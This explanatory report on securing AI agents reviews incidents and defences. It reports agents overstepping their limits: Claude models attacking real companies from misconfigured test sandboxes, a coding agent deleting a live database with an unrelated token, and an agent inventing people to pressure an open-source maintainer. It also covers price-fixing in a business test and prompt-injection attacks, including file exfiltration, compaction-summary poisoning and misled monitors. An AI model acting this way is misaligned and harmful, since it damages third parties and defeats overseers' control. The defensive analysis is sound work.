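Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents, one more than the company had disclosed in July. In each, a Claude model was taking a security test that required finding a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's computers. The testers intended the model to attack only simulated machines in a sealed environment, but a misconfiguration left the environment open to the internet. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation and set no limits on where the model could search.

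In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. In a third, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

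The permission to withhold was internet access. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation would not have hindered the exercise, which the testers had meant to run offline. A quarantine or labels would probably have made no difference, because the models had been assigned to attack a computer and chose the wrong ones without any outsider steering them.

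At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating real systems as simulated. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident, with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model generally continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

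Later models behave better, but not well enough to make up for a missing network block. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models stated before acting that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. A working network block would have protected the real companies from any of these models.

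### The AI Security Institute's exercise

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

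AISI had intended the agents to solve the challenge on a simulated network. But it had given them open internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' misuse filters. The sandbox worked as configured, and no agent tried to break out of it. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, in which an agent exceeds its task using access it already has, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls.

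The agents needed to download tools, but not to open accounts, send messages or propose changes to other people's software. AISI could have installed the tools beforehand, or had ordinary code fetch them from an approved list of sites. Either would have prevented the attempt on the open-source project. AISI already used finer network controls in its other tests and is now adding them to this kind of test. It will also require a reason each time someone wants to give an agent internet access.

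A clearer task might also have helped, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within the rules. But agents also overstepped when they had the instructions they needed, so fixing the prompt would not have been enough.

### The deleted database

The best-known case from ordinary work happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, described it in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When a password didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token from an unrelated file. The volume held the live customer database, and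 deleting it also deleted the backups.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's account with its hosting provider, Railway. Crane had written that every token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that Railway already offered narrower tokens, but that its process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. He also reports that all the data has since been recovered.

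They agree on the main point, that the token allowed far more than its job required. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are mostly limited to one project or environment. That might not have been enough, because someone who manages a live website's domains presumably needs access to the live environment. Crane also asks for tokens limited by type of action. A token that could only edit domains would have prevented the deletion, and so would a sandbox that contained only the files for the staging job.

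Labels would probably have let the deletion through, since the token came from the company's own files and no stranger was involved. Written rules didn't prevent it either. Crane presents the agent's later explanation, which lists the rules it had broken, as a confession. Such an explanation is weak evidence of why a model acted, and the rule the agent quotes against destructive commands concerns a tool for managing code, not databases. But Crane seems right that such rules are advice to the model, and that enforcement has to come from the services it uses.

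Railway has also made the mistake easier to undo. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the interface that programs use deleted volumes immediately. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the same delay now applies to both.

### Relying on one barrier

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. A misconfigured sandbox stays open in every run until somebody notices, unlike a model's mistakes, which vary from run to run. Anthropic found its first three incidents only in July, by searching 141,006 past runs, although the earliest dated from April. That search missed the fourth incident, from January.

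Adding a second barrier helps most if the two fail for unrelated reasons. If each fails independently in 1% of runs, both would fail in only one run in 10,000. In Anthropic's tests, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, which was true only while the sandbox worked. Once the sandbox was open, that statement gave the model a reason to treat any company it could reach as part of the simulation, so the prompt did not serve as a second barrier. Anthropic now recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet", which remains useful if the sandbox fails.

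Monitoring can have the same weakness. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the reasoning led the monitor, itself a model, to conclude that the environment was simulated. A network block can't fail this way. Anthropic's live monitors, which can stop an action before it takes effect, caught the behaviour reliably.

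Under Anthropic's new rules for outside testers, the sandbox by default has no internet access and connects only to the service that runs the model, with the access keys kept outside. Testers should check these barriers before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirm that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for a solution elsewhere.

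Even a correctly configured sandbox can fail. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to leave a sealed test environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A sandbox can contain a planning model that has poor judgement, but only if the model can't find a flaw in the sandbox. That becomes less safe to assume as models get better at finding flaws.

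### Harm with permissions the task needed

In all three cases above, the designer could have withheld a permission that the task didn't need, but sometimes the task needs every permission the agent has. Qu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of four coding agents deleted the backup.

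An agent needs some way to remove files in order to tidy a folder, and a sandbox containing only that folder would let it delete everything inside. Code could restrict the agent to file types that are almost always rubbish, but the agent would then leave behind any rubbish with an ordinary name. It is better to withhold permanent deletion and have code move the files the agent selects to a recycling folder. The agent can still mistake a backup for rubbish, but the user can recover it.

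Undoing an action doesn't help when the harm is complete as soon as the agent acts. Anthropic reports that in a business test, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing after earlier describing it as unethical. An agent that runs a shop has to set prices and may have good reasons to write to other firms. It needs no other permissions to make an illegal agreement with a competitor. The designer could forbid contact with competitors or have code calculate prices from costs, but either would take away part of the agent's job. If the agent keeps both subtasks, the remaining safeguards are the model's own judgement and whoever reviews its messages.

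## The cost in usefulness

Forbidding the shop's agent to contact competitors would take away part of its job, and most confined designs have similar drawbacks. A confined agent may complete fewer tasks, use more computation and take more engineering to build. If it stops for approvals, it also takes up its users' time.

The number of tasks lost to confinement is the difference in utility between a confined agent and an unconfined one when both run the same model and neither is under attack. Utility under attack is less useful for this comparison because it mixes the loss with the benefit of the defence. In tests by Wen and colleagues, an undefended agent completed 63.5% of AgentDojo's tasks normally and 48.3% under attack, so a defence could lose several tasks and still raise the completion rate under attack.

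### Paying a bill and following a file

One of AgentDojo's tasks is to pay the bill in a named file. A planning model can work out the steps from the request alone: read the file, then send the money. The request doesn't state the amount, but a program can pass it from the first step to the second. If the user instead asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, nobody can list the steps until the file has been read. This is a dynamic task, one whose later steps depend on what the agent finds along the way.

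Many tasks lie in between. "Book the cheapest of these hotels" depends on prices that the planning model hasn't seen, but its program can compare them. "If my flight is late, email the driver" needs a program with one branch. Planning gets harder as the number of possible situations grows, and it fails completely for a file that could contain any instruction.

Designs that prevent untrusted text from determining an agent's actions deliberately give up some dynamic tasks, such as following the instructions in a file. Both the file and a stranger's calendar entry may contain instructions, but the user asked the agent to follow only those in the file.

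### CaMeL on AgentDojo

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, which tracks values through a fixed program, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, against 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, or about three times as many tokens for each task completed. A token is a short piece of text, and developers usually pay for models by the token.

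The number of tasks lost depends heavily on the planning model. A net loss of one task in twelve seems small for such strong protection, but with the weaker GPT-4o-mini and no attack, Wen and colleagues found that CaMeL completed only 30.0% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for the undefended agent. A weak model probably makes more mistakes when it has to write a whole program without seeing any data.

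AgentDojo also favors CaMeL. According to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan. An agent that failed all six would lose about six percentage points, so the benchmark could hardly reveal a weakness at such tasks.

### AgentDyn

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 dynamic tasks, with 20 each for shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday chores such as paying bills. The tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and involve about three applications each.

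Every task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, when the agent tries to buy something, the shop may tell it to enter a one-time password just sent by email. When it uploads code, GitHub may report a conflict and tell it to download the latest version first. An agent that ignores every instruction outside the user's request can't finish these tasks.

Li and colleagues tested ten defences. DRIFT, which plans its steps in advance and has a model judge any departures, did best among those that restrict an agent's actions. These are some of the results, with utility measured when there was no attack:

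| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks that succeeded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 71.7% | 0.9% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 28.3% | 0.2% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 10.0% | 1.7% | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

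With GPT-4o, the undefended agent completed 32 of the 60 tasks, DRIFT 18, Progent 4 and CaMeL none. The tool filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request but were needed later, such as the one for reading email. Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions from a large set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool. PIGuard also lost most tasks, because it couldn't tell helpful instructions from malicious ones, so designs that restrict actions aren't the only ones that reduce usefulness.

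Confinement looks worse in the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where DRIFT reduced the attack success rate by less than one percentage point and cut the number of completed tasks by more than half. However, the test used AgentDojo's standard attack, which newer models resist well. An attack that Li and colleagues designed for these scenarios succeeded 3.0% of the time against the undefended Sonnet 4.5, and they expect that stronger attacks are possible.

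### Whether zero is a fair score

The main results use older models because Li and colleagues think that developers have trained newer ones on the standard attack. That is a good reason to use older models for measuring security, but newer ones might also plan better and so lose fewer tasks. The full results cover twelve models, including GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2.5, and CaMeL scored zero with all of them. Progent did best with Kimi K2.5, at 28.3%, compared with 71.7% for the undefended agent.

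DRIFT's effect differed surprisingly between models. It raised the score of Qwen3 235B, a fairly weak model, from 23.3% to 36.7%, perhaps because having a plan kept the model on task. GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.7% to 1.7%, a drop so large that it may reflect a poor fit between that model and DRIFT's software more than any general harm from planning. Three of the six people who wrote *AgentDyn* also helped design DRIFT, so an independent comparison would be useful.

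Agents often stopped to ask the user before doing something unexpected, such as fetching a one-time password, so Li and colleagues told them to finish "without requesting user confirmation". This instruction makes automatic testing possible, but it affects every score by removing the usual way for a confined agent to handle a step it didn't plan. The benchmark therefore measures what confined agents can do alone, and they might do much better if a person could answer their questions.

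A cautious designer might want an agent to ignore some of the helpful instructions. In one, a friend emails the user a request to buy a light bulb, along with the username and password of the friend's account to pay for it. A company might reasonably forbid its agent to log in with a password it found in an email, and the agent would then fail that task on the benchmark.

CaMeL completed none of these 60 tasks, but that result follows almost directly from how Li and colleagues chose them, and it doesn't measure how common such tasks are in ordinary work. As a rough illustration, suppose CaMeL completes 77% of plannable tasks and no dynamic ones, while an undefended agent completes 84% and 53% respectively. If a tenth of the tasks are dynamic, CaMeL completes 69% of all tasks and the undefended agent 81%. If half are dynamic, they complete 39% and 69%. These percentages come from different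 models, but they show why a company should look at its own mix of tasks before choosing a design.

A fixed program could also handle some of the steps that CaMeL failed on. Shops often ask for one-time passwords, so a planning model could include a branch that finds the latest message from the shop, has a quarantined model extract the six digits, and enters them. This would require better instructions for the planning model and tools that support such a branch. It would not help with a friend's to-do list.

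### The survey of 41 defences

Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 defences published by October 2025 and concluded that 34 can't handle what they call context-dependent tasks, in which the agent has to decide what to do based on something it reads. One of their examples is a user who asks an agent to follow the commands in a ReadMe, the file of instructions that comes with most software. A few of the 34 can handle these tasks if a person steps in.

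The count is based on judgements about each design rather than tests, and it is too pessimistic in places. CaMeL is among the 34, yet the paper's definition of context-dependent tasks includes filling in an account number from a document and choosing between two branches, and CaMeL's programs can do both. SecAlign, which trains models to ignore injected instructions, is also among them, but a later model trained in a similar way completed 55.0% of AgentDyn's tasks.

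It is also too optimistic about some of the remaining seven, which include FIDES, Progent and DRIFT. Progent and DRIFT can adapt their rules or plans during a task, but on AgentDyn each still lost nearly half or more of the tasks that GPT-4o could otherwise complete. In Wang and colleagues' own test of context-dependent tasks, Progent completed fewer than 30%. It stopped nearly all attacks that switched the agent to a forbidden tool, but did little against those that changed an input or led the agent down the wrong branch.

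Designers should measure computation as well as completed tasks. In the same test, Task Shield, which has a model check whether each action serves the user's request, took 3.1 times as long as an undefended agent. MELON, which runs the agent twice, took 1.9 times as long. Progent took 79% as long, mainly because it refused many tasks early.

Engineering effort varies just as much. Wang and colleagues report that 22 of the 41 defences attach to an existing agent from outside, while seven require large changes to its structure and four require a different model. Narisetty and colleagues note that a developer must rewrite an agent to use CaMeL but can put Progent between an existing agent and its tools. The designs that are hardest to install tend to offer the strongest guarantees.

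### Recovering lost tasks

Wen and colleagues built AgentSys to keep an agent flexible by controlling what the main agent receives from each tool. Before a call, the main agent lists the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A separate worker reads the tool's output and returns only those fields. If the worker needs more information, it can call other tools.

When a worker attempts an action with outside effects, such as sending a message, a second model compares the action with the user's request. This checker never receives raw tool output. If it rejects the action, another model removes anything in the tool output that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again.

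On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys completed 64.4% of tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent's 63.5%, and cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to 0.8%. Progent completed 63.4% of tasks and DRIFT 58.5%. Wen and colleagues attribute AgentSys's small gain to a shorter context window, which helps the model focus on the request, though the difference is only about one task. Without its checks and retries, AgentSys completed 56.1% of tasks.

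AgentSys gains this flexibility partly by giving up a strict guarantee. The fields may contain free text, so a stranger's instruction can still reach the main agent inside a field such as "name", and the checker is a model that an attacker might mislead. Wen and colleagues also didn't test AgentSys on AgentDyn. Since AgentDojo has so few dynamic tasks, the result shows that separating the models needn't reduce usefulness much on ordinary tasks, but it doesn't show how well AgentSys handles the tasks that CaMeL failed.

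Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) did use AgentDyn in *Environment Steering*. Their software checks where the values in each call came from, and when it blocks a call, it tells the agent how to correct it. In one task, the user wants to buy a shirt again. While looking for a verification code, the agent opens an email with an injected instruction to buy something else. The rules require the product number to come from the user's order history, so the software blocks the purchase and directs the agent back to that history. With this help, agents completed more of AgentDyn's tasks than without a defence, and no attacks succeeded.

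The method depends on good rules for each task, which a model drafted and the researchers checked by hand. One rule specifies the T-shirt the user wants, and its error message includes an instruction to buy the shirt from the order history. An undefended agent gets no such hint, so part of the defended agent's improvement probably comes from being given some of the answer. A company could write rules like this for a purchase its staff make every day, but could hardly write them for every request they might think of.

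Helping an agent carry on after a blocked call seems to make it much more useful. *APPA* (2026) describes an agent that completed 176 of 200 tasks (88%) on a benchmark called Bench-Corp. The agent completed 35.0% without its "remedy plans" and 56.5% without the ability to split work into separate branches. No attacks succeeded in any of these versions, so both features added usefulness without a measured loss of security.

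### Agents that operate a computer

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* shows that a planning model can do some of the work of operating a computer through its screen without seeing the screen. A fixed plan seems a particularly bad fit for this work, because an agent normally looks at the screen before every click. To make it possible, the planning model writes a long program that repeatedly queries a quarantined model about what is on the screen, compares the answer with an expected item, such as a cookie banner, and takes the matching branch. The programs average 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo's tasks.

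The main result is that the confined agent keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, if it gets five attempts at each task and only one has to work. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unconfined, the confined agent completed 62 within five attempts but only 31 (28%) on the first. The lower figure is a better guide to ordinary use, because a user may have no reliable way to pick the successful plan, and a failed attempt may already have changed something.

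The paper also reports that confinement improved a small open model's score by 19%, but this compares the confined model's score over three attempts with the unconfined model's ordinary score. On a single attempt, the confined model did slightly worse. A stronger model also wrote its plans, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confinement.

With general instructions, the confined agent completed 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts. It completed 35 after the researchers told the planning model how to handle common situations and check its assumptions. They describe this engineering work as comparable to building other full computer-use agents. The finished system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unconfined agent. A version based on FIDES, which consults the planning model again at every step, used 29.6 times as many and completed a similar share of tasks.

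### Building narrow applications

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues respond to these losses by recommending applications built for particular jobs, where the designer knows which actions the job needs and where untrusted text enters. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while it depends on the current kind of language model.

This makes the poor results on AgentDyn less worrying for many businesses. The online shop's refund system never has to follow a stranger's to-do list, and its designer can prepare for one-time passwords if the payment service uses them. Adding a feature takes more work than with a general agent, but most refunds follow the same few steps.

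The advice is less helpful to someone who wants an assistant, because their requests are unpredictable. A person might ask it to renew a parking permit on Monday and dispute a phone bill on Tuesday, and no company is likely to build a separate application for each. Narrow applications keep the common subtasks and lose the rare ones, which people are also least likely to have automated already.

### The coding agent

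Coding is the hardest of the ten cases that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss, because programmers value an agent that can read unfamiliar documentation, install packages and change its approach when something fails. Anything the agent reads or installs from outside could contain a prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe three designs for a coding agent.

Asking the user to approve sensitive actions removes much of the benefit of automation, and an attacker can avoid the question. A hijacked agent that would need approval to install a malicious package can instead add a line of code that requires it. When the program fails to run, the user may install the missing package without thinking.

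In the second design, the agent can use only trusted documentation and code when it does anything sensitive. This works for a company with its own approved packages, but the agent can't look up an unusual error on a public forum.

The third and safest design has a quarantined model turn outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The agent sees no explanations or examples, so it might learn that a function takes a number called "timeout" but not whether the number is in seconds or milliseconds. The loss of usefulness could be large, as it was for the bug fixer that Jacob and colleagues limited to typed answers. The design is also not completely safe, because a short instruction can still fit in a name.

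A less strict approach lets the agent read anything but limits what its programs can do. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes software that checks system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or contacts a website. In tests on coding tasks, the software cut successful attacks from 338 out of 340 to 36, and it offered the best combination of security and completed tasks among the defences compared. About one attack in ten still succeeded, which is too many for an agent that holds a company's passwords.

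Such an agent could work in a sandbox with no passwords and no access to the company's other systems. It could then follow a package's README, and an attacker who planted malicious instructions there could steal little. But the agent's code has to leave the sandbox to be useful, so someone must check it for lines that shouldn't be there.

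## The work left to people: approvals and policies

Confined designs leave many jobs to people, such as checking a coding agent's code before it leaves the sandbox. When a designer takes a choice away from the model, ordinary code may make that choice, someone may settle it beforehand in a policy, or the agent may stop and ask the user. In the schedule task, code looks up John's address, a policy forbids attachments, and the user confirms any address that isn't in the contacts. Someone also has to write the code and keep the policy up to date.

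### When an agent has to ask

A confined agent usually has to ask the user for approval when untrusted data must determine an action, such as when the user wants it to add any meeting requested by email to the calendar. CaMeL and some other systems do this. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences, because an attacker can try to deceive the user, and frequent requests wear users down.

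The user may also not know the answer. Suppose the agent finds an address for Bob in an email and asks whether to use it. A user who already knew Bob's address could answer, but would have had less reason to ask the agent to find it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs may not be in the action they are approving. Emailing a file to a colleague looks harmless even if the agent copied the salary list into it three steps earlier. A system with labels could help by showing the user that Bob's address came from a stranger's email.

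Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how often a design needs a person to intervene. One is the total number of interventions on the tasks the agent completes. The other, TCR@k, is the share of tasks it completes with at most k interventions each. If an agent completes five of ten tasks alone, three after one approval each and two after four approvals each, its TCR@0 is 50%, its TCR@1 is 80%, and the total is 11 interventions. Both measures are calculated as if the person approves every request, so they don't test anyone's judgement.

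### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked permission before it changed files or ran most commands. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks, with users paying less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts, compared with 93% in the company's earlier figures.

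The approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they do push back on some questions, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. Their settings are stronger evidence of carelessness. By June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

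Anthropic also reports a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

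Fatigue could explain the decline, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest to click. The testers had no systems of their own at risk, so a developer guarding a live database would probably do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automatic check.

People had trouble with permission requests long before agents. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) cites research on Android phones to argue that people may grant an app too many permissions just to use it.

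### Eleven hours of attention

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each of which asks for approval 40 times a day, and a careful answer takes 20 seconds. Answering all 2,000 requests takes about 11 hours a day, not counting the time people need to get back to what they were doing. At two seconds per request, one person could answer them all in just over an hour, but two seconds is barely enough time to read a command.

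If one request in a thousand is dangerous, the reviewer gets two dangerous requests a day among 1,998 safe ones. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the dangerous requests, as the testers did, would approve both on about three days out of four.

A sandbox can remove most of the requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code. The user chooses the folders and internet addresses the agent may use, and the agent asks only when it tries to go beyond them. Anthropic later reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84%, without giving the number of users or sessions. The same cut would leave the company with 320 requests a day, or about an hour and 47 minutes of attention. The remaining requests may need more than 20 seconds each, because they concern the actions the sandbox was meant to prevent.

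### Letting a classifier approve

Claude Code's auto mode passes most of the remaining approvals to a second model, called a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and make edits inside the project folder without a check. For most other actions, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the tools returned. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and a stranger's text can't reach the classifier directly.

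The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block the action if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it then reasons at length and may reverse the decision. The agent can respond to a block by looking for a safer way to do the job, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

| Actions tested | Mistake | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
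| 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped | Allowed the action | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Allowed the action | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

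In the study of 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%). It caught 800 that the testers approved, while the testers caught six that it allowed. Using both checks would have stopped 943 (89.6%), so a second check by a tired person adds almost nothing. A careful person could add much more, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

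Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the study because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

### Who writes the policies

A single policy can decide thousands of requests in advance. Developers usually write the permanent rules, such as a shop's refund limit. Administrators decide which services a company's agents may reach, and users may set limits for their own tasks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 systems and found that 15 ask for approval during a task and 16 have someone configure the agent's limits. It warns that configured limits tend to widen over time without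 narrowing again. This seems natural, since a missing permission stops someone's work, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

Wang and colleagues found that 10 of 41 defences rely on users to state their intent, for example by writing a policy or authorising a data transfer between isolated parts of the system. They leave open whether users are willing and able to do this. Someone who wants an agent to dispute a phone bill probably won't write rules for the inputs to each tool.

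Claude Code's users are mostly developers, who can understand a command before approving it. Anthropic decided not to expect this expertise from users of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork instead runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has shared, and administrators can restrict which folders users can share.

Experts also write bad policies. Cowork's rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give Claude an attacker's access key and tell it to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The software checked the destination and let the files through. Anthropic had treated its list as a set of permitted destinations, but each entry also permitted everything a program could do at that address. The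 software now accepts only the access token it issued for the current session.

### Policies written by a model

Writing a policy for every request takes too long for most people, so Tsai and Bagdasarian built Conseca, which has a model write it. The model sees the user's request, descriptions of the tools and any other information the developer has marked as trusted. It writes rules for each tool and a plain-language reason for each rule, and code enforces the rules. A developer can have the user approve the policy before the task begins, which replaces many small approvals with one larger one.

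In one example, Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets it send mail from her account to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids it from deleting anything. The stated reason for the sending rule is that the recipient must be on a list of work contacts, but the rule accepts any address at the company. Conseca relies on experts to notice such mismatches, and a user who read only the reason would miss this one.

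Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks. Over five trials, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security flaws. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

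Conseca uses a model to write the policy, so a model still makes choices that the designer withheld from the agent, such as who may receive Alice's mail. But the policy writer makes these choices before the agent reads a stranger's email, and it produces a short list of rules that a person can check. This greatly limits what an attacker can influence, provided the developer is right about which information to trust. The prototype trusts file names, which a stranger can sometimes choose.

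The objection is stronger for the model's own mistakes. If Alice's request is ambiguous, the policy writer may misunderstand it just as the planning model would, and code will then enforce the mistaken policy. Having a person read the policy would help, but a user who approves 97% of prompts may approve policies just as readily. A company's permanent rules can limit the damage.

Progent also has a model write its rules, but gives that model more discretion by letting it revise them after reading tool results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that hostile text in those results may lead the model to loosen the limits. Developers can set Progent to refuse all changes that would allow new actions, approve them all or ask a person. Approving them all leaves the decision to the model, while refusing them all prevents the agent from carrying out Alice's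 to-do list if that requires tools her original request didn't mention.

A policy based on the user's request also fails if an attacker wrote the request. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, testing the company's defences, tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps and an instruction to send the employee's cloud password file to an outside address. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 runs. A model writing a policy from that prompt would have had good reason to allow the transfer, because the request appeared to come from the user. Blocking the outside address or keeping the password file out of Claude's reach would have prevented the transfer.

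### When the conversation is shortened

When a long task fills an agent's context window, the software replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary written by a model, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each time, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user.

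Compacting a conversation misleads a policy writer that infers the user's request from the latest user message, when that message is now the summary. Suppose a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March, and one transaction contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the question doesn't call for one. After compaction, the summary lists the payment as unfinished work. The policy writer treats the payment as the user's request and allows one transfer to the attacker's account.

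Progent normally writes one initial policy per session, but Fei and colleagues had it write a new one for each request. They did this because the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 two-task sessions when the first policy was frozen, compared with 41 of 60 when each request got its own policy. When a small model wrote the summaries, Progent gave almost no protection against attacks after compaction, which succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 without it.

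More capable models often flagged injected instructions in their summaries but rarely flagged false data. In one test, the user had said which account the rent should go to, and an attacker's notice stated a different account as fact. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

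Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that a policy allows payment to the account in a legitimate record, and p_A the probability for a forged one. If the system has only the text to go on,

p_L − p_A ≤ TV

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how well the best possible test can distinguish the two kinds of text, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If a forged notice looks exactly like a real one, TV is 0, and a system that accepts 90% of real notices must accept at least 90% of forged ones.

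The proposed remedy is to record who wrote each message. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to every user message when it arrives and keeps the exact words. After compaction, the agent reads the summary, but the policy writer receives only the tagged messages. If one is missing, altered or out of order, the policy allows nothing. No attack succeeded in 40 test cases. An attacker may still be able to stop the agent from working, but can't widen its permissions. The tags don't help if the user asks the agent to pay whatever account a document names, because the user's words contain no account number.

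### Whether confinement saves attention

A confined agent can require much less attention than one that asks about everything. Suppose an administrator spends eight hours setting up a sandbox that cuts requests by 84%. The company with 50 agents saves more than nine hours a day, so it recovers the setup time on the first day. One person with a single agent saves about 11 minutes a day and needs 43 days to recover it, which may be why many users choose a broad rule or turn the prompts off.

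Confining an agent takes more attention than letting it run without asking for approval, at least until something goes wrong. Someone has to maintain the policies, investigate blocked actions and answer the remaining requests. Confinement can also make other kinds of oversight harder. Companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so Anthropic gave administrators activity logs to read afterwards, which it acknowledges are no substitute for live monitoring.

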